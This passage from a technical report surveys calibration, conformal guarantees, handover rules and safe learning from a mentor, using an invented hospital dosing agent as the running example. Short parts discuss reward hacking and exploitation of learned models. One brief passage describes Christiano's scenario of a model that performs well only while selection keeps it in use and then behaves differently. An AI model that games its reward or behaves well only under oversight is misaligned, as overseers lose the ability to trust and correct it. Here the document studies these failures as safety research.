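Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on recorded data without trying out new actions. It can't correct an overrated action by testing it, so many methods instead subtract a penalty for uncertainty. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every option's score s is within u of its true value v, where u may differ between options. Let the agent choose the option c with the highest s − u. Then for every other option a,

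v_c ≥ s_c − u_c ≥ s_a − u_a ≥ v_a − 2u_a

So the chosen option is at most 2u_a worse than any alternative a. This bound depends on the uncertainty about the good alternative, which is small if the records contain many examples of it. If the agent took the option with the highest score instead, the loss could be as large as u_a + u_c, and u_c may be very large. The same proof works when the options are whole policies.

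In the hospital, a 20 mg dose might score 70 ± 5 and an 80 mg dose 90 ± 40. The pessimistic agent compares the low ends of these ranges, 65 and 50, and gives 20 mg. If 80 mg was better, the agent never finds out. The bound also needs error margins that hold for all options at once, and a neural network doesn't provide them. MOReL, a method described in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, applies the idea to planning by treating any transition where the model's uncertainty is too high as the end of the run.

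Huang and colleagues developed a pessimistic alternative to best-of-n. Its penalty depends on the average ratio π/π₀, while KL uses only the ratio's logarithm. For the policy in the heavy-tailed example, KL is 0.02 but the average ratio is about a million, so the new penalty would rule that policy out. On GSM8K, its accuracy didn't fall as the number of candidates grew. Huang and colleagues also proved that in some problems any method falls short of the policy one would like to match by at least ¼·√(C·ε²), where C is that policy's average ratio and ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on reference answers. With C = 100 and a typical error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the bound is 0.125.

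Developers often estimate the uncertainty with an ensemble. They train several networks with different random seeds, then use the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Averaging five networks with independent errors would reduce the overrating for 50 doses from 2.25 to 1.0 standard deviations of a single network's error. But networks trained on the same records share many errors. If half the variance of each dose's error is common to all five, the overrating is still 1.7 standard deviations, and disagreement between the networks can't reveal the common part. The title of a study of reward models by Eisenstein and others (2023) states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Five networks also take about five times as much computation to train and run as one.

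### Fresh labels on the chosen options

The most direct way to address the cause is to label the options that the search picks and retrain the network on them, much as DAgger does with the situations a network gets into. In the robot experiment with imaginary grasps, the researchers let the trained planner act, retrained the world model on the resulting runs, and retrained the planner. On harder goals, the success rate rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with one world model and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another. The imaginary grasps became much rarer in the model where the researchers had found them, but they say it is still unclear when exploitation will return.

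For reward models, Gao and colleagues calculated from their curves that covering the same total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, raises the final gold reward by β·d·ln k compared with a single round. A second round adds 0.69·β·d, but a tenth adds only 0.11·β·d. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which the team didn't test. The survey also reports that retraining on new feedback slows overoptimisation, but that the gains shrink.

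Developers can also restore the held-out guarantee by collecting new labels for a random sample of the agent's choices, as long as the network and the search procedure stay fixed. Each label depends on the dose's true outcome, though, and a doctor who reviews a proposed dose can only judge what would probably have happened. If the hospital later lets the agent compare 500 doses instead of 50, the developers have to repeat the test, because a wider search may pick different doses.

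## Turning outputs into decisions at a stated risk

Once the search has produced a dose, the invented hospital's agent still has to decide whether to give it. Whether a 3% risk of a dangerous drop in blood pressure is acceptable depends on how the harm from such a drop compares with the benefit of the dose.

Suppose a dose that causes no fall is worth 1, a fall costs 50, and withholding the dose is worth 0. If the risk of a fall is p, giving the dose is worth on average

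(1 − p) − 50p = 1 − 51p

This is positive only when p is below 1/51, or about 2%. At a risk of 1%, the agent gains 0.49 per dose. If the network outputs 1% for doses whose real risk is 4%, the agent still gives them and loses 1.04 on each.

Doctors may disagree about the figure of 50. Decision curve analysis shows how much the disagreement matters by comparing, over a range of cutoffs, the benefit of acting on the predictions with the benefit of treating everyone or no one. In *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, Asare (2026) applies this method to networks that classify brain scans, but warns that a curve calculated from old records doesn't show that patients would do better.

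### Calibration and how to measure it

A network is calibrated if the probabilities it gives match the observed frequencies. Among all cases to which it gives probability p, the event should happen in a share p:

P(Y = 1 given f(X) = p) = p

Calibration is not the same as accuracy. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a network that always outputs the event's overall frequency. If 10% of the proposed doses are dangerous, a network that outputs 10% for every dose is perfectly calibrated but useless, because the agent would never give a dose.

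Calibration also depends on what the network can observe. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy trained a world model on camera images of a robot tilting opaque bottles, half of which were empty. They then ran 50 trials with a bottle full of rice. The model's predicted risk was below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor predicted such a low risk for a spill only once. Without that sensor, even a perfectly calibrated model would average over full and empty bottles, and so understate the risk for the full ones.

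The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Developers sort the test cases into bins by predicted probability, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and calculate

ECE = Σ (share of cases in the bin) × |average predicted probability − observed frequency|

When there are many categories, they usually compare the probability of the network's top answer with how often that answer is right.

Errors within a bin can cancel out. Suppose the network predicts a risk of 1% for half the cases in the lowest bin and 7% for the other half, when the real risk is 4% for all of them. The average prediction and the observed frequency are both 4%, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE. But the agent gives every dose rated 1% and loses 1.04 on each. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a finding by Kumar and others that binning tends to make the ECE too low because of this kind of cancellation.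 Bins with few cases tend to make it too high, because chance alone makes predictions and frequencies differ.

For the dosing agent, checking the probabilities near the cutoff directly makes more sense. If 3 of 300 doses with a predicted fall risk of 1% cause a fall, the exact 95% upper limit on the real risk is 2.6%, which is too high to justify giving them. If 10 of 1,000 such doses cause a fall, the limit is 1.7%, which is low enough.

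### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides z, the input to the network's final sigmoid σ, by a constant T, so the output becomes σ(z/T). Developers choose T on validation cases, usually by minimising the log loss, without changing the network's weights. A T above 1 moves every probability towards 50%, and a T below 1 moves it away from 50%.

A probability of 1% corresponds to z = −4.60. Dividing by T = 1.45 gives −3.17, which corresponds to 4%. The same T turns 10% into 18% and 90% into 82%. The ranking of the doses doesn't change, so the method can't reduce accuracy, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out. But it can change the agent's decisions, because a dose with an estimated risk of 1% before the correction is now above the cutoff.

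A single constant can't correct every pattern of error. If the network understates the risk everywhere, a T above 1 lowers the probabilities above 50%, which are already too low. Platt scaling adds a shift, σ(az + b), which can raise every probability. Neither method changes the order of the cases (as long as a is positive), so neither can separate two groups of patients with the same z.

### How well calibrated are current models?

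In 2017, Guo and others found that the image networks of the time were systematically overconfident, and proposed temperature scaling to correct this. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that newer networks were underconfident instead. ConvNeXt, for example, was right on 86.2% of ImageNet images but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.016. The older Vision Transformer was less accurate (81.8%) but better calibrated before scaling, which reduced its ECE from 0.038 to 0.021.

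Temperature scaling can make calibration worse when the inputs change. The newer networks were underconfident, so when badly damaged images lowered their accuracy, it moved closer to their confidence and their calibration improved. For one of them, EVA, temperature scaling removed the underconfidence and raised the ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two most severe levels of damage. Hekler and colleagues also found that the pattern on ImageNet didn't hold on four collections of medical images, so the hospital would have to measure calibration on its own cases.

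People often ask language models to state their confidence in words or numbers. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on 100 open conjectures in geometry. The model's average stated chance of success was 62%, but it succeeded about 10% of the time. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between probability and outcome, was 0.351, worse than the score of about 0.09 that a constant forecast of 10% would have received. The stated probabilities still contained some information, because they were higher for solved problems than for unsolved ones more often than not.

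The gap is smaller for ordinary questions. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), when GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of around 98%, it was right about 82% of the time. It stated nearly the same confidence for almost all its answers, so rescaling could lower its average confidence to 82% but couldn't show which answers were wrong. In the same paper, Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that the larger model of each generation had the better Brier score, but newer models weren't always better than older ones.

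### Decision calibration

The agent can make good use of probabilities that aren't right in every case. Decision calibration requires them to be right on average within each group of cases that leads to the same action. The value of a dose, 1 − 51p, is linear in the risk p, so the average value of the doses the agent gives depends only on their average risk. If the agent predicts that average risk correctly, it also estimates the average value correctly.

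Giving the dose is then also the better choice for the group as a whole. Every predicted risk in the group is below 1/51, so the average predicted risk is too, and it equals the average real risk. By the same argument, withholding is better for the other group. In the example with predictions of 1% and 7%, the agent gives only the doses rated 1%, and their real risk is 4%. Checking each action separately therefore finds the error that was hidden when the predictions were binned together. To check the doses the agent withholds, the developers need cases where a doctor gave such a dose.

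Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues note in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) that decision calibration suits an agent that maximises average value. An agent that must limit how often things go badly wrong needs a guarantee about individual outcomes.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction works with any network, however badly calibrated. It produces a set of possible answers, called a prediction set, that is guaranteed to contain the true answer with a chosen probability.

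Suppose the hospital has another network that predicts a patient's lowest blood pressure over the next hour. The developers take N = 999 cases that they didn't use for training, each from a different stay. They calculate a score for each case, here the size of the prediction error, and sort the scores. For a miss rate of α, the cutoff is the k-th smallest score, where

k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

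With a miss rate of 5%, k = 1,000 × 0.95 = 950. If the 950th smallest error is 12 mmHg and the network predicts 85 for a new patient, the prediction set is 73 to 97. The agent can then give the dose only if this whole range is above the danger level.

The proof requires the 999 cases and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 cases is equally probable. I.i.d. cases are always exchangeable. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 (ignoring ties, which can only increase coverage). If its rank is 950 or lower, at most 949 of the other scores are below it, so the 950th smallest of them is above it and the prediction set contains the truth. If its rank is 951 or higher, at least 950 of the other scores are below it, and the set does not contain the truth. The probability of coverage is therefore 950/1,000, or 95%.

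This 95% is an average over possible draws of the calibration cases. For a particular set of 999 cases, the real coverage is usually between 93.6% and 96.3%. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter version that accounts for this variation. To be 95% sure that coverage is at least 95%, that version would use the 988th smallest score instead of the 950th.

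The 95% is also an average over patients. The sets could contain the truth for only 50% of the patients in one tenth of the hospital and for all the other patients (0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 100% = 95%). The 95% also applies to a single decision, so a stay with 48 decisions would have 2.4 misses on average. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues avoid this problem by using the largest error in a whole run as the score. The sets then contain the truth at every step of the run with the chosen probability, but the set at each step is wider.

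Conformal risk control extends the method from misses to other losses. Suppose a network lists possible complications, and the loss is the share of the real complications missing from the list. A longer list can only reduce this loss. The developers choose the shortest list for which

(total loss on the N cases + B) / (N + 1) ≤ α

where B is the largest possible loss for one case. The expected loss on a new case is then at most α. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the formula allows 49 misses in 999 cases, which gives the 950th score again.

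Some losses can rise as well as fall as a system becomes more cautious. For example, when a system removes doubtful claims from a medical answer, the share of false claims among those left can rise if it removes a true one. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) handles this by starting from the safest setting and stopping before the first one that fails the test. Its guarantee includes an extra term for how much the result depends on any single calibration case. In an experiment on answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, the method kept the share of false claims at or below each target and usually retained more true claims than older methods.

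### A separate guarantee for each action

An agent can use a prediction set by choosing the action whose worst outcome within the set is best. Zhu and colleagues credit Kiyani and others with proving that this max-min rule is optimal for an agent that wants the best guaranteed outcome and accepts that the guarantee fails in a fraction α of cases.

These failures may all come from one action. If the agent gives the full dose to 5% of patients, a guarantee of 95% allows every one of those doses to turn out worse than guaranteed. Zhu and colleagues therefore require, for each action a,

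P(outcome at least as good as guaranteed, given that the agent chooses a) ≥ 1 − α

The method uses a different threshold for each action. Changing one threshold changes which patients get which action, so the method chooses all the thresholds together, trying each possible label for the new case. The guarantee requires exchangeable cases and a finite list of actions, so the hospital would have to round its doses to a few fixed sizes. The theorem also assumes that the computer finds the exact minimum of a complicated function, but in practice the computer only approaches that minimum step by step.

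On chest X-rays with four diagnoses and four possible actions, the new method was the only one tested that kept the miss rate for every action at the 5% target. It also made fewer critical errors. Its prediction sets contained an average of 3.37 of the four diagnoses, compared with 3.25 for the method with only an overall guarantee. These sets rule out very little, although ruling out a single disease may be enough to make a treatment acceptable. The new method selected quarantine for 2.7% of patients, while the other methods never selected it.

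### Limiting how many patients a treatment harms

A bad outcome after a treatment doesn't prove that the treatment caused it. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, count a patient as harmed only if the outcome is bad with the treatment and would have been good without it. Nobody ever observes both outcomes for the same patient. Their method still guarantees that

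P(the agent treats the patient and the treatment does harm) ≤ α

The simplest version uses patients from a randomised trial who received the treatment. Suppose there are 999 of them and α is 2.5%. A network, trained on other patients, predicts each patient's chance of a good outcome with the treatment. For a new patient, the agent counts the trial patients who had a bad outcome although their predicted chance was at least as high. It calculates

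p-value = (1 + count) / (1 + 999)

and treats the new patient if this is at most 2.5%, so the count can be at most 24.

The guarantee comes from ranking the 999 trial patients and the new one together. Patients with bad outcomes come first, and among them, those with the best predicted chances come first. By exchangeability, the new patient has a 2.5% chance of being among the first 25. If the treatment would turn out badly for the new patient, their place in the ranking is 1 + count. The probability that the agent treats them and the outcome is bad is therefore at most 2.5%. This limit also covers harm, which is less common than bad outcomes. The full method also uses untreated trial patients, which lets the agent treat more people with the same guarantee.

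Jin and Egami applied the method to a trial in which a chatbot tried to talk people out of conspiracy beliefs. They counted a person as harmed if the conversation led them to keep a belief they would otherwise have given up. Among 667 test participants, the estimated harm rate from treating everyone was 3.92%. Two versions of the method, with a target of 2.5%, lowered the estimate to 2.47% and 2.07% while still treating more than 90% of participants. The standard errors were about 0.9 percentage points, so the trial alone can't confirm that the rates were below the target. In simulations, where the researchers knew each person's outcomes with and without treatment, the method stayed within its target, while three alternatives far exceeded theirs.

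The guarantee limits the share of all patients whom the agent treats and harms, not the share of treated patients whom it harms. If the agent treats only 5% of patients, half of those treated could be harmed without breaking the 2.5% limit. Jin and Egami point out that treating a random 2.5% of people always satisfies the guarantee, however dangerous the treatment is. The guarantee is also only approximate here, because the hospital has records of doctors' choices rather than a randomised trial. It requires a good model of either how doctors choose or how patients respond, as well as records of everything that influenced both the choice and the response.

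### When the agent's actions break exchangeability

An agent can break exchangeability by searching, because the calibration cases don't represent the doses that a search favours. Its actions can also break exchangeability, because they change what it observes next. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give the example of a driverless car. Developers calibrate predictions of pedestrians' movements while the car drives slowly, and the results allow it to drive faster. But pedestrians react differently to a faster car, so the old calibration cases no longer apply. Calibrating on new cases would change the safety margin, and therefore the car's plan, again.

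Their solution adds a margin for the change of plan. Suppose calibration with the current plan shows that pedestrians stay within 1.2 metres of their predicted path. If the new plan can move them by at most 0.3 metres more, the car keeps a margin of 1.5 metres. It then collects data with the new plan, recalibrates and repeats the process. The guarantee holds in every round, but the developers need a safe plan to start with and a reliable limit on how strongly pedestrians react. Adaptive conformal methods, which adjust the cutoff after each miss, don't need such a limit, but they only control the average miss rate over time.

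Prinster and colleagues' conformal policy control uses the fact that an agent knows how its own choices have changed, even if it doesn't know how the world responds. It starts from a safe policy π₀, such as the doctors' usual practice, whose risk is already acceptable. The developers also have a new policy π that should work better but may be unsafe. For a limit β, the agent uses a mixture in which the probability of each action is proportional to

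min(π(action), β·π₀(action))

A very small β gives the safe policy, and a very large β gives the new one. The developers estimate the risk for each β by reweighting the safe policy's recorded cases, and they include an allowance for the worst possible loss on the next case. They raise β as far as they can without the estimate exceeding α.

Limiting this ratio is a much stronger constraint than the KL penalty, which can let a rare but disastrous action become far more common. If the doctors choose the wrong dose 0.2% of the time, and the agent is never more than five times as likely as they are to choose any given dose, then the agent's error rate on the same patients is at most 1%. The agent also never gives a dose that no doctor would give.

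The guarantee is that the expected loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α)·ε

where ε measures how much β would change, in relative terms, if one calibration case were different. With α = 5%, B = 1 and ε = 0.02, the limit is 6.9%. The theorem assumes exact weights, but these take too long to compute, so the experiments used approximations. In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for a simulated problem in molecular design. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the rules of the problem. With control, the rate followed the chosen limit, and limits above 60% even led to slightly better designs, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. In another experiment, which selected training data for a prediction model, the method kept violations to a target of 20%.

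These risks are much higher than a hospital would accept, and the guarantee is an average over patients. It also assumes that the mix of situations stays the same, but a patient's condition at noon depends on the doses given that morning. The developers could treat a whole stay as one action, but the ratio for the stay would then be the product of 48 hourly ratios. If the agent is up to 1.1 times as likely as the doctors to choose each dose, the ratio for the stay can reach 97. To keep it below 5, the agent could be at most about 1.03 times as likely as the doctors to choose any dose in any hour, which leaves it very little room to improve on them.

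## Deciding when the network should hand over

An agent can abstain from acting on its network's output and pass the case to a person or a fallback, such as a standard dose. In the invented hospital, the agent could handle the routine hours and leave the doubtful ones to a doctor. But the agent has to recognise the doubtful cases itself, often with the same network whose reliability is in question.

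### Answering only some of the cases

Selective prediction combines a network with a rule for choosing which cases it answers. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to work on character recognition from 1957. Developers usually rank cases by the network's confidence and hand over the lowest-ranked ones.

For the dosing agent, the doubtful cases are those with a predicted risk near the cutoff of about 2%. Suppose the developers rank their 10,000 held-out cases by distance from that cutoff and get these results (all invented):

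| Share of cases the agent answers | Errors on those cases | Error rate | Exact upper limit | Total errors if doctors get 1% of the other cases wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 0.20% | 0.29% | 20 |
| 95% | 9 | 0.09% | 0.17% | 14 |
| 90% | 5 | 0.06% | 0.12% | 15 |
| 80% | 3 | 0.04% | 0.10% | 23 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.04% | 0.13% | 52 |

Handing over the most doubtful 5% of cases removes more than half of the network's errors. Two errors remain even when the agent answers only half the cases, because the network gave those answers high confidence. If the developers choose a row after seeing the results, they must also correct for having compared five rows, which raises the limit at 90% from 0.12% to 0.15%.

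The last column shows that handing over more cases can make the whole system worse. The network gets 11 of the 500 most doubtful cases wrong (2.2%), so a doctor with an error rate of 1% improves on it. It gets only 4 of the next 500 wrong (0.8%), so the doctor does slightly worse on those. Handing over more cases may stop helping earlier than this, because ambiguous measurements can mislead doctors too.

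Instead of acting or handing over straight away, the agent may be able to gather more information. The National Academies give the example of a car that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead. It should slow down and move closer until it can. A dosing agent could likewise ask for another blood pressure reading before it involves a doctor.

This curve applies only to cases from the same source as the held-out cases. On a new kind of patient, the network may assign high confidence to a wrong answer.

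### Why a network can miss what is new

Novelty detection, or out-of-distribution detection, is meant to flag cases that come from a different source than the training cases. Many detectors compare a network's hidden-layer values for a new case with its values for known cases. The National Academies explain that detection is never perfect because a network learns to represent only the differences that its training task required.

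Suppose one of the dosing network's inputs records whether a patient is on dialysis, and it was 0 for every training patient. The derivative for each weight on that input contains the input as a factor, as in the training step worked by hand, so the data never change those weights, and weight decay shrinks them towards zero. The hidden layers then hold almost the same numbers for a dialysis patient as for an otherwise identical patient, and a detector that reads those layers can't distinguish the two patients.

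A simple check of the raw inputs would catch this case. It wouldn't catch a new disease that nobody recorded, and it could easily miss a new combination of familiar values. Developers try to reduce the problem by training on data as varied as possible, but they can't be sure that the data vary in every way that will matter.

### When novelty detection is learnable

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines when any method could succeed at detecting novel cases. The learner trains only on familiar cases, but in use an unknown share α of cases is novel. Detection is learnable if the learner's error approaches the lowest error that any rule in its class can achieve as the training data grow. This must hold for every α and every pair of familiar and novel sources under consideration.

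If the two sources overlap, this is generally impossible. In the simplest version, the detector only has to label each case "familiar" or "novel". Since the training data contain no novel cases, the learned rule can't depend on α, and its error in use is

(1 − α) × (share of familiar cases it flags) + α × (share of novel cases it misses)

A rule that flags nothing makes no errors when α is 0, and a rule that flags everything makes almost none when α is close to 1. To do about as well as both rules, the learner must flag almost no familiar cases and miss almost no novel ones. No rule can do both when the same input can come from either source. The faster-absorbed drug is an extreme example because it leaves the network's inputs unchanged.

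Keeping the sources from overlapping isn't enough. Fang and colleagues prove that fully connected networks, the kind this report describes, can learn detection for every non-overlapping pair of sources only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Rounding the hospital's measurements makes that number finite, but it was 10⁴⁰ in the earlier example, and a learner may need a comparable number of cases. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the impossibility results to AUC, the probability that a familiar case gets a higher familiarity score than a novel one, so choosing a better threshold can't make detection learnable in those settings.

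In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) relaxed the requirement by letting the amount of training data depend on the familiar source. Detection still isn't learnable if we know only that the familiar and novel sources don't overlap, which disproves a conjecture from the earlier work. But it becomes learnable if every novel case is more than some known distance from every possible familiar one. The detector then accepts a case as familiar only if it lies within that distance of a training case. It never accepts a novel case, and it wrongly flags fewer familiar cases as the training data grow.

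These results suggest that detectors work best on cases that look very different from the training data, such as photographs of textures shown to a network that reads digits. The hospital should worry more about patients whose measurements look ordinary but whose bodies respond differently.

### Using unlabelled cases from the new source

Goldwasser and colleagues obtain a guarantee for arbitrary new inputs by giving the learner more information. It receives labelled cases from the training source and a batch of unlabelled cases from the source in use. Their method, Rejectron, works like this:

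1. Train a network on the labelled cases.
2. Search for another network in the same class that agrees with it on the training cases but disagrees on many of the new ones.
3. Hand over every case on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the search finds no such network.

The method assumes that the true rule belongs to the class and stays the same once the network is in use. If the trained network were wrong on many of the remaining new cases, the true rule would match it on the training cases but differ on those new ones. The search would then have found the true rule, or another network that does the same.

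The guarantee is that, with high probability,

share of training-source cases handed over + share of cases in use answered wrongly ≤ ε

where ε is of the order of √(d/n) for n training cases and a class of VC dimension d. If the source didn't change, the order would be d/n. With d = 20 and a million cases, that is 0.45% instead of 0.002%, leaving out constants and logarithms. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method can avoid the square root.

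No method can guarantee a low handover rate in use, because most of the new cases may be unpredictable. The rate in use can exceed the rate on the training source by at most the total variation distance between the two sources, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of cases. For the kidney hospital, where the share of kidney patients rises from 1% to 20%, the distance is 19 points. If ε were 1%, the agent would hand over at most 20% of its cases there. If the sources don't overlap, the distance is 100 points and the agent may hand over every case.

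In one experiment, Goldwasser and colleagues trained on lower-case letters and tested on a mix of lower-case and capital letters. A variant of the method answered accurately and mostly handed over capitals. In another experiment, they found letters that the network misread and repeated them many times in the test. A rule fixed before anyone sees the test cases can't protect against this, because an adversary needs to find only one error that the rule accepts.

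Large neural networks can fit random labels, so an unrestricted search would find a disagreement on almost any new case, and the network would hand over almost everything. The hospital also can't wait for a batch of patients before choosing a dose, although it could run the check every night to look for suspicious clusters. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that handovers can affect some groups of people more than others, in which case it may be better to collect more varied data or not use machine learning.

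### "Knows what it knows" learning

In 2008, Li, Littman and Walsh proposed the "knows what it knows" (KWIK) framework. Cases arrive one at a time, in an order that an adversary may choose. For each case, the learner must either answer accurately or say "I don't know", and if it abstains, it is shown the right answer. The theory limits how often the learner has to abstain.

Suppose a drug is safe below some cutoff dose, and there are 1,000 possible cutoffs. The learner keeps a list of the cutoffs that fit every result so far, and answers only when they all agree. Each time it says "I don't know", the result it then sees rules out at least one cutoff, so it abstains at most 999 times. It reaches 999 if the doses arrive in increasing order and each proves safe, because each result then rules out only one cutoff.

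A learner that is allowed to make mistakes needs far less help. If it always sides with the majority of the remaining cutoffs, each mistake removes at least half of them, so it makes at most nine mistakes and never abstains. If it is allowed only one mistake, it can side with the majority when the minority has at most 31 cutoffs and abstain otherwise, which leads to at most about 60 abstentions. Goldwasser and colleagues credit Sayedi and others with studying this trade-off between mistakes and abstentions. They also note that even intervals on a line are impossible to learn under such rules, because the list of possible endpoints is infinite.

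### How many mistakes, but not when

The limit of nine mistakes is a mistake bound. In *Handling adversarial errors* (2016), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that theory can provide a limit on how many mistakes a learner makes, but can't predict when it will make them. No matter how thorough the training, the learner will later meet some features of the world that were missing from its data. He therefore recommends designing systems that would survive a few mistakes at the worst possible moments.

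Such a bound also requires the learner to keep receiving feedback. If the hospital freezes its network, the network can repeat one mistake indefinitely. If a doctor reviews a random 1% of decisions, each mistake that the bound counts becomes an average of 100 bad decisions, of which the doctor corrects only the last, so nine mistakes would mean about 900 bad doses. About one time in twenty, the correction takes about 300 decisions or more. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, prove a general version, in which feedback on k of T decisions multiplies the bound by T/k.

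Random checks can take even longer to find a problem that affects only a small part of the task. Christiano imagines asking a system whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is even or odd. To check the answer, one asks the same question about each half of the range, tests whether the answers are consistent, and repeats this with a randomly chosen half until a single number is left, which a person checks. If the system's only error is to count 1 as prime, its original answer is wrong but all its answers are consistent. The check reaches the number 1 in only one run out of 8,000.

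Christiano also describes situations, which he calls somewhat outlandish, where the bad timing would not be a coincidence. Training might select a model that performs well only because good performance keeps it in use, and that behaves differently once the selection stops.

The hospital can tolerate a few reversible mistakes while it waits for the corrections to work. But if one dose can kill a patient, limiting the number of mistakes gives little protection unless something also limits the harm each one can do.

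### Asking a mentor about irreversible steps

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, start from mistakes that nobody can undo. At each step t, the agent observes an input x and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μₜ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximise

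μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

which is the chance of getting through all T steps safely. Ordinary learning theory adds the payoffs up instead. An agent with 47 perfectly safe hours and one certain catastrophe has an average payoff of 0.98, but a product of 0.

The agent never observes the payoffs, because in real life people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. Its regret is the product of the mentor's payoffs minus the product of its own. As the number of steps T grows, both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help should go to zero.

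To learn anything about cases on which it didn't ask, the agent needs an assumption that links them to the others. Plaut and colleagues call theirs local generalisation. If π(x) is the mentor's action for input x, then for any other input x′,

|μₜ(x, π(x)) − μₜ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

Copying what the mentor did in a similar case is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do now. If L were 0.001 per kilogram, giving a 72 kg patient the dose a doctor chose for an otherwise identical 70 kg patient would add at most 0.2 percentage points of risk.

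### The impossibility result and the algorithm

Local generalisation alone does not make the problem solvable in general. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which the agent asks its mentor for help goes to zero, the worst-case regret goes to 1. In that worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though the mentor is always safe.

The proof divides the range of inputs, from 0 to 1, into many short sections. Each section has its own safe action, unrelated to the safe actions in other sections, and the wrong action adds a small risk that is greatest in the middle of the section. Suppose the agent makes a million decisions, L is 1, there are 10,000 sections and the agent asks 1,000 questions. In at least 9,000 sections it can only guess, and it guesses wrong about half the time. That makes about 450,000 wrong decisions, each adding an average risk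 of 1 in 40,000, so the agent's chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 75,000.

The safe actions in this construction follow no pattern that the agent could learn. The positive theorem therefore assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known, learnable class. The class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner. Alternatively, a finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are never too concentrated in one small region. The algorithm then works as follows:

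1. Keep a list of candidate policies, each with a weight.
2. At randomly chosen steps, ask the mentor and lower the weight of every candidate that disagrees with the answer.
3. At other steps, draw a candidate at random, favouring those with high weights, and see which action it proposes.
4. Look through the unfamiliar cases on which the mentor gave help and chose that same action. If even the nearest one is too far away, ask the mentor. Otherwise, take the action.

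The weights limit how often the agent departs from the mentor's choice, though not when, and the distance check limits the harm from each departure. With the right distance threshold, the number of departures times the largest possible harm from each one goes to zero as T grows. For inputs with n measurements, the regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)), ignoring logarithms and other factors.

### When actions change what comes next

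That theorem compares the agent and the mentor on the same inputs, even though a dose affects the patient's later condition. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues removes this limitation. The agent and the mentor start from the same state, each then faces the results of its own actions, and nobody resets the agent. The agent must also earn reward, not just avoid catastrophe. Its regret includes the whole loss from a catastrophe, whereas some older definitions would count an agent as successful if it caused a catastrophe and then did as well as it still could.

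The proof splits the regret into the loss from reaching worse states than the mentor would and the loss from choosing worse actions in the states the agent does reach. An algorithm that avoids catastrophe for every payoff function satisfying local generalisation limits both. The total regret and the number of questions then grow at most in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), again ignoring logarithms and other factors. Both go to zero as a share of T, though the total regret may keep growing.

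The exponent shows how slowly the agent becomes independent. With one measurement, the run must get 16 times longer to halve the bound on the share of steps at which the agent asks a question. With twenty measurements, as the dosing network might have, the run must get about 4 trillion times longer. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest that starting from recorded data could improve the bounds considerably.

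### The Bayesian alternative

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda take a different approach to learning from a demonstrator without resets. Their imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. It asks for help with the remaining probability. Suppose one model of a doctor assigns probability 0.9 to a 5 mg dose and 0.1 to a 10 mg dose, and another assigns 0.7 and 0.3. The imitator gives 5 mg with probability 0.7, gives 10 mg with probability 0.1, and asks the doctor with probability 0.2.

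As long as the true model is in the set, the imitator is never more likely than the doctor to take any given action, so an event that would be unlikely under the doctor stays unlikely under the imitator. This also offers some protection against the badly timed mistakes Christiano describes. If a false model agrees with the true one until a critical moment, their disagreement at that moment makes the imitator ask for help.

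This approach doesn't need a measure of similarity between cases. But the initial set of models must include the true one, or something close to it, and the computer must update the probability of every model. Plaut and colleagues avoided Bayesian methods because these updates are often infeasible in complex environments. A short list of models makes the updates easy but is less likely to include an accurate model of a real doctor.

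### Do the assumptions hold in the hospital?

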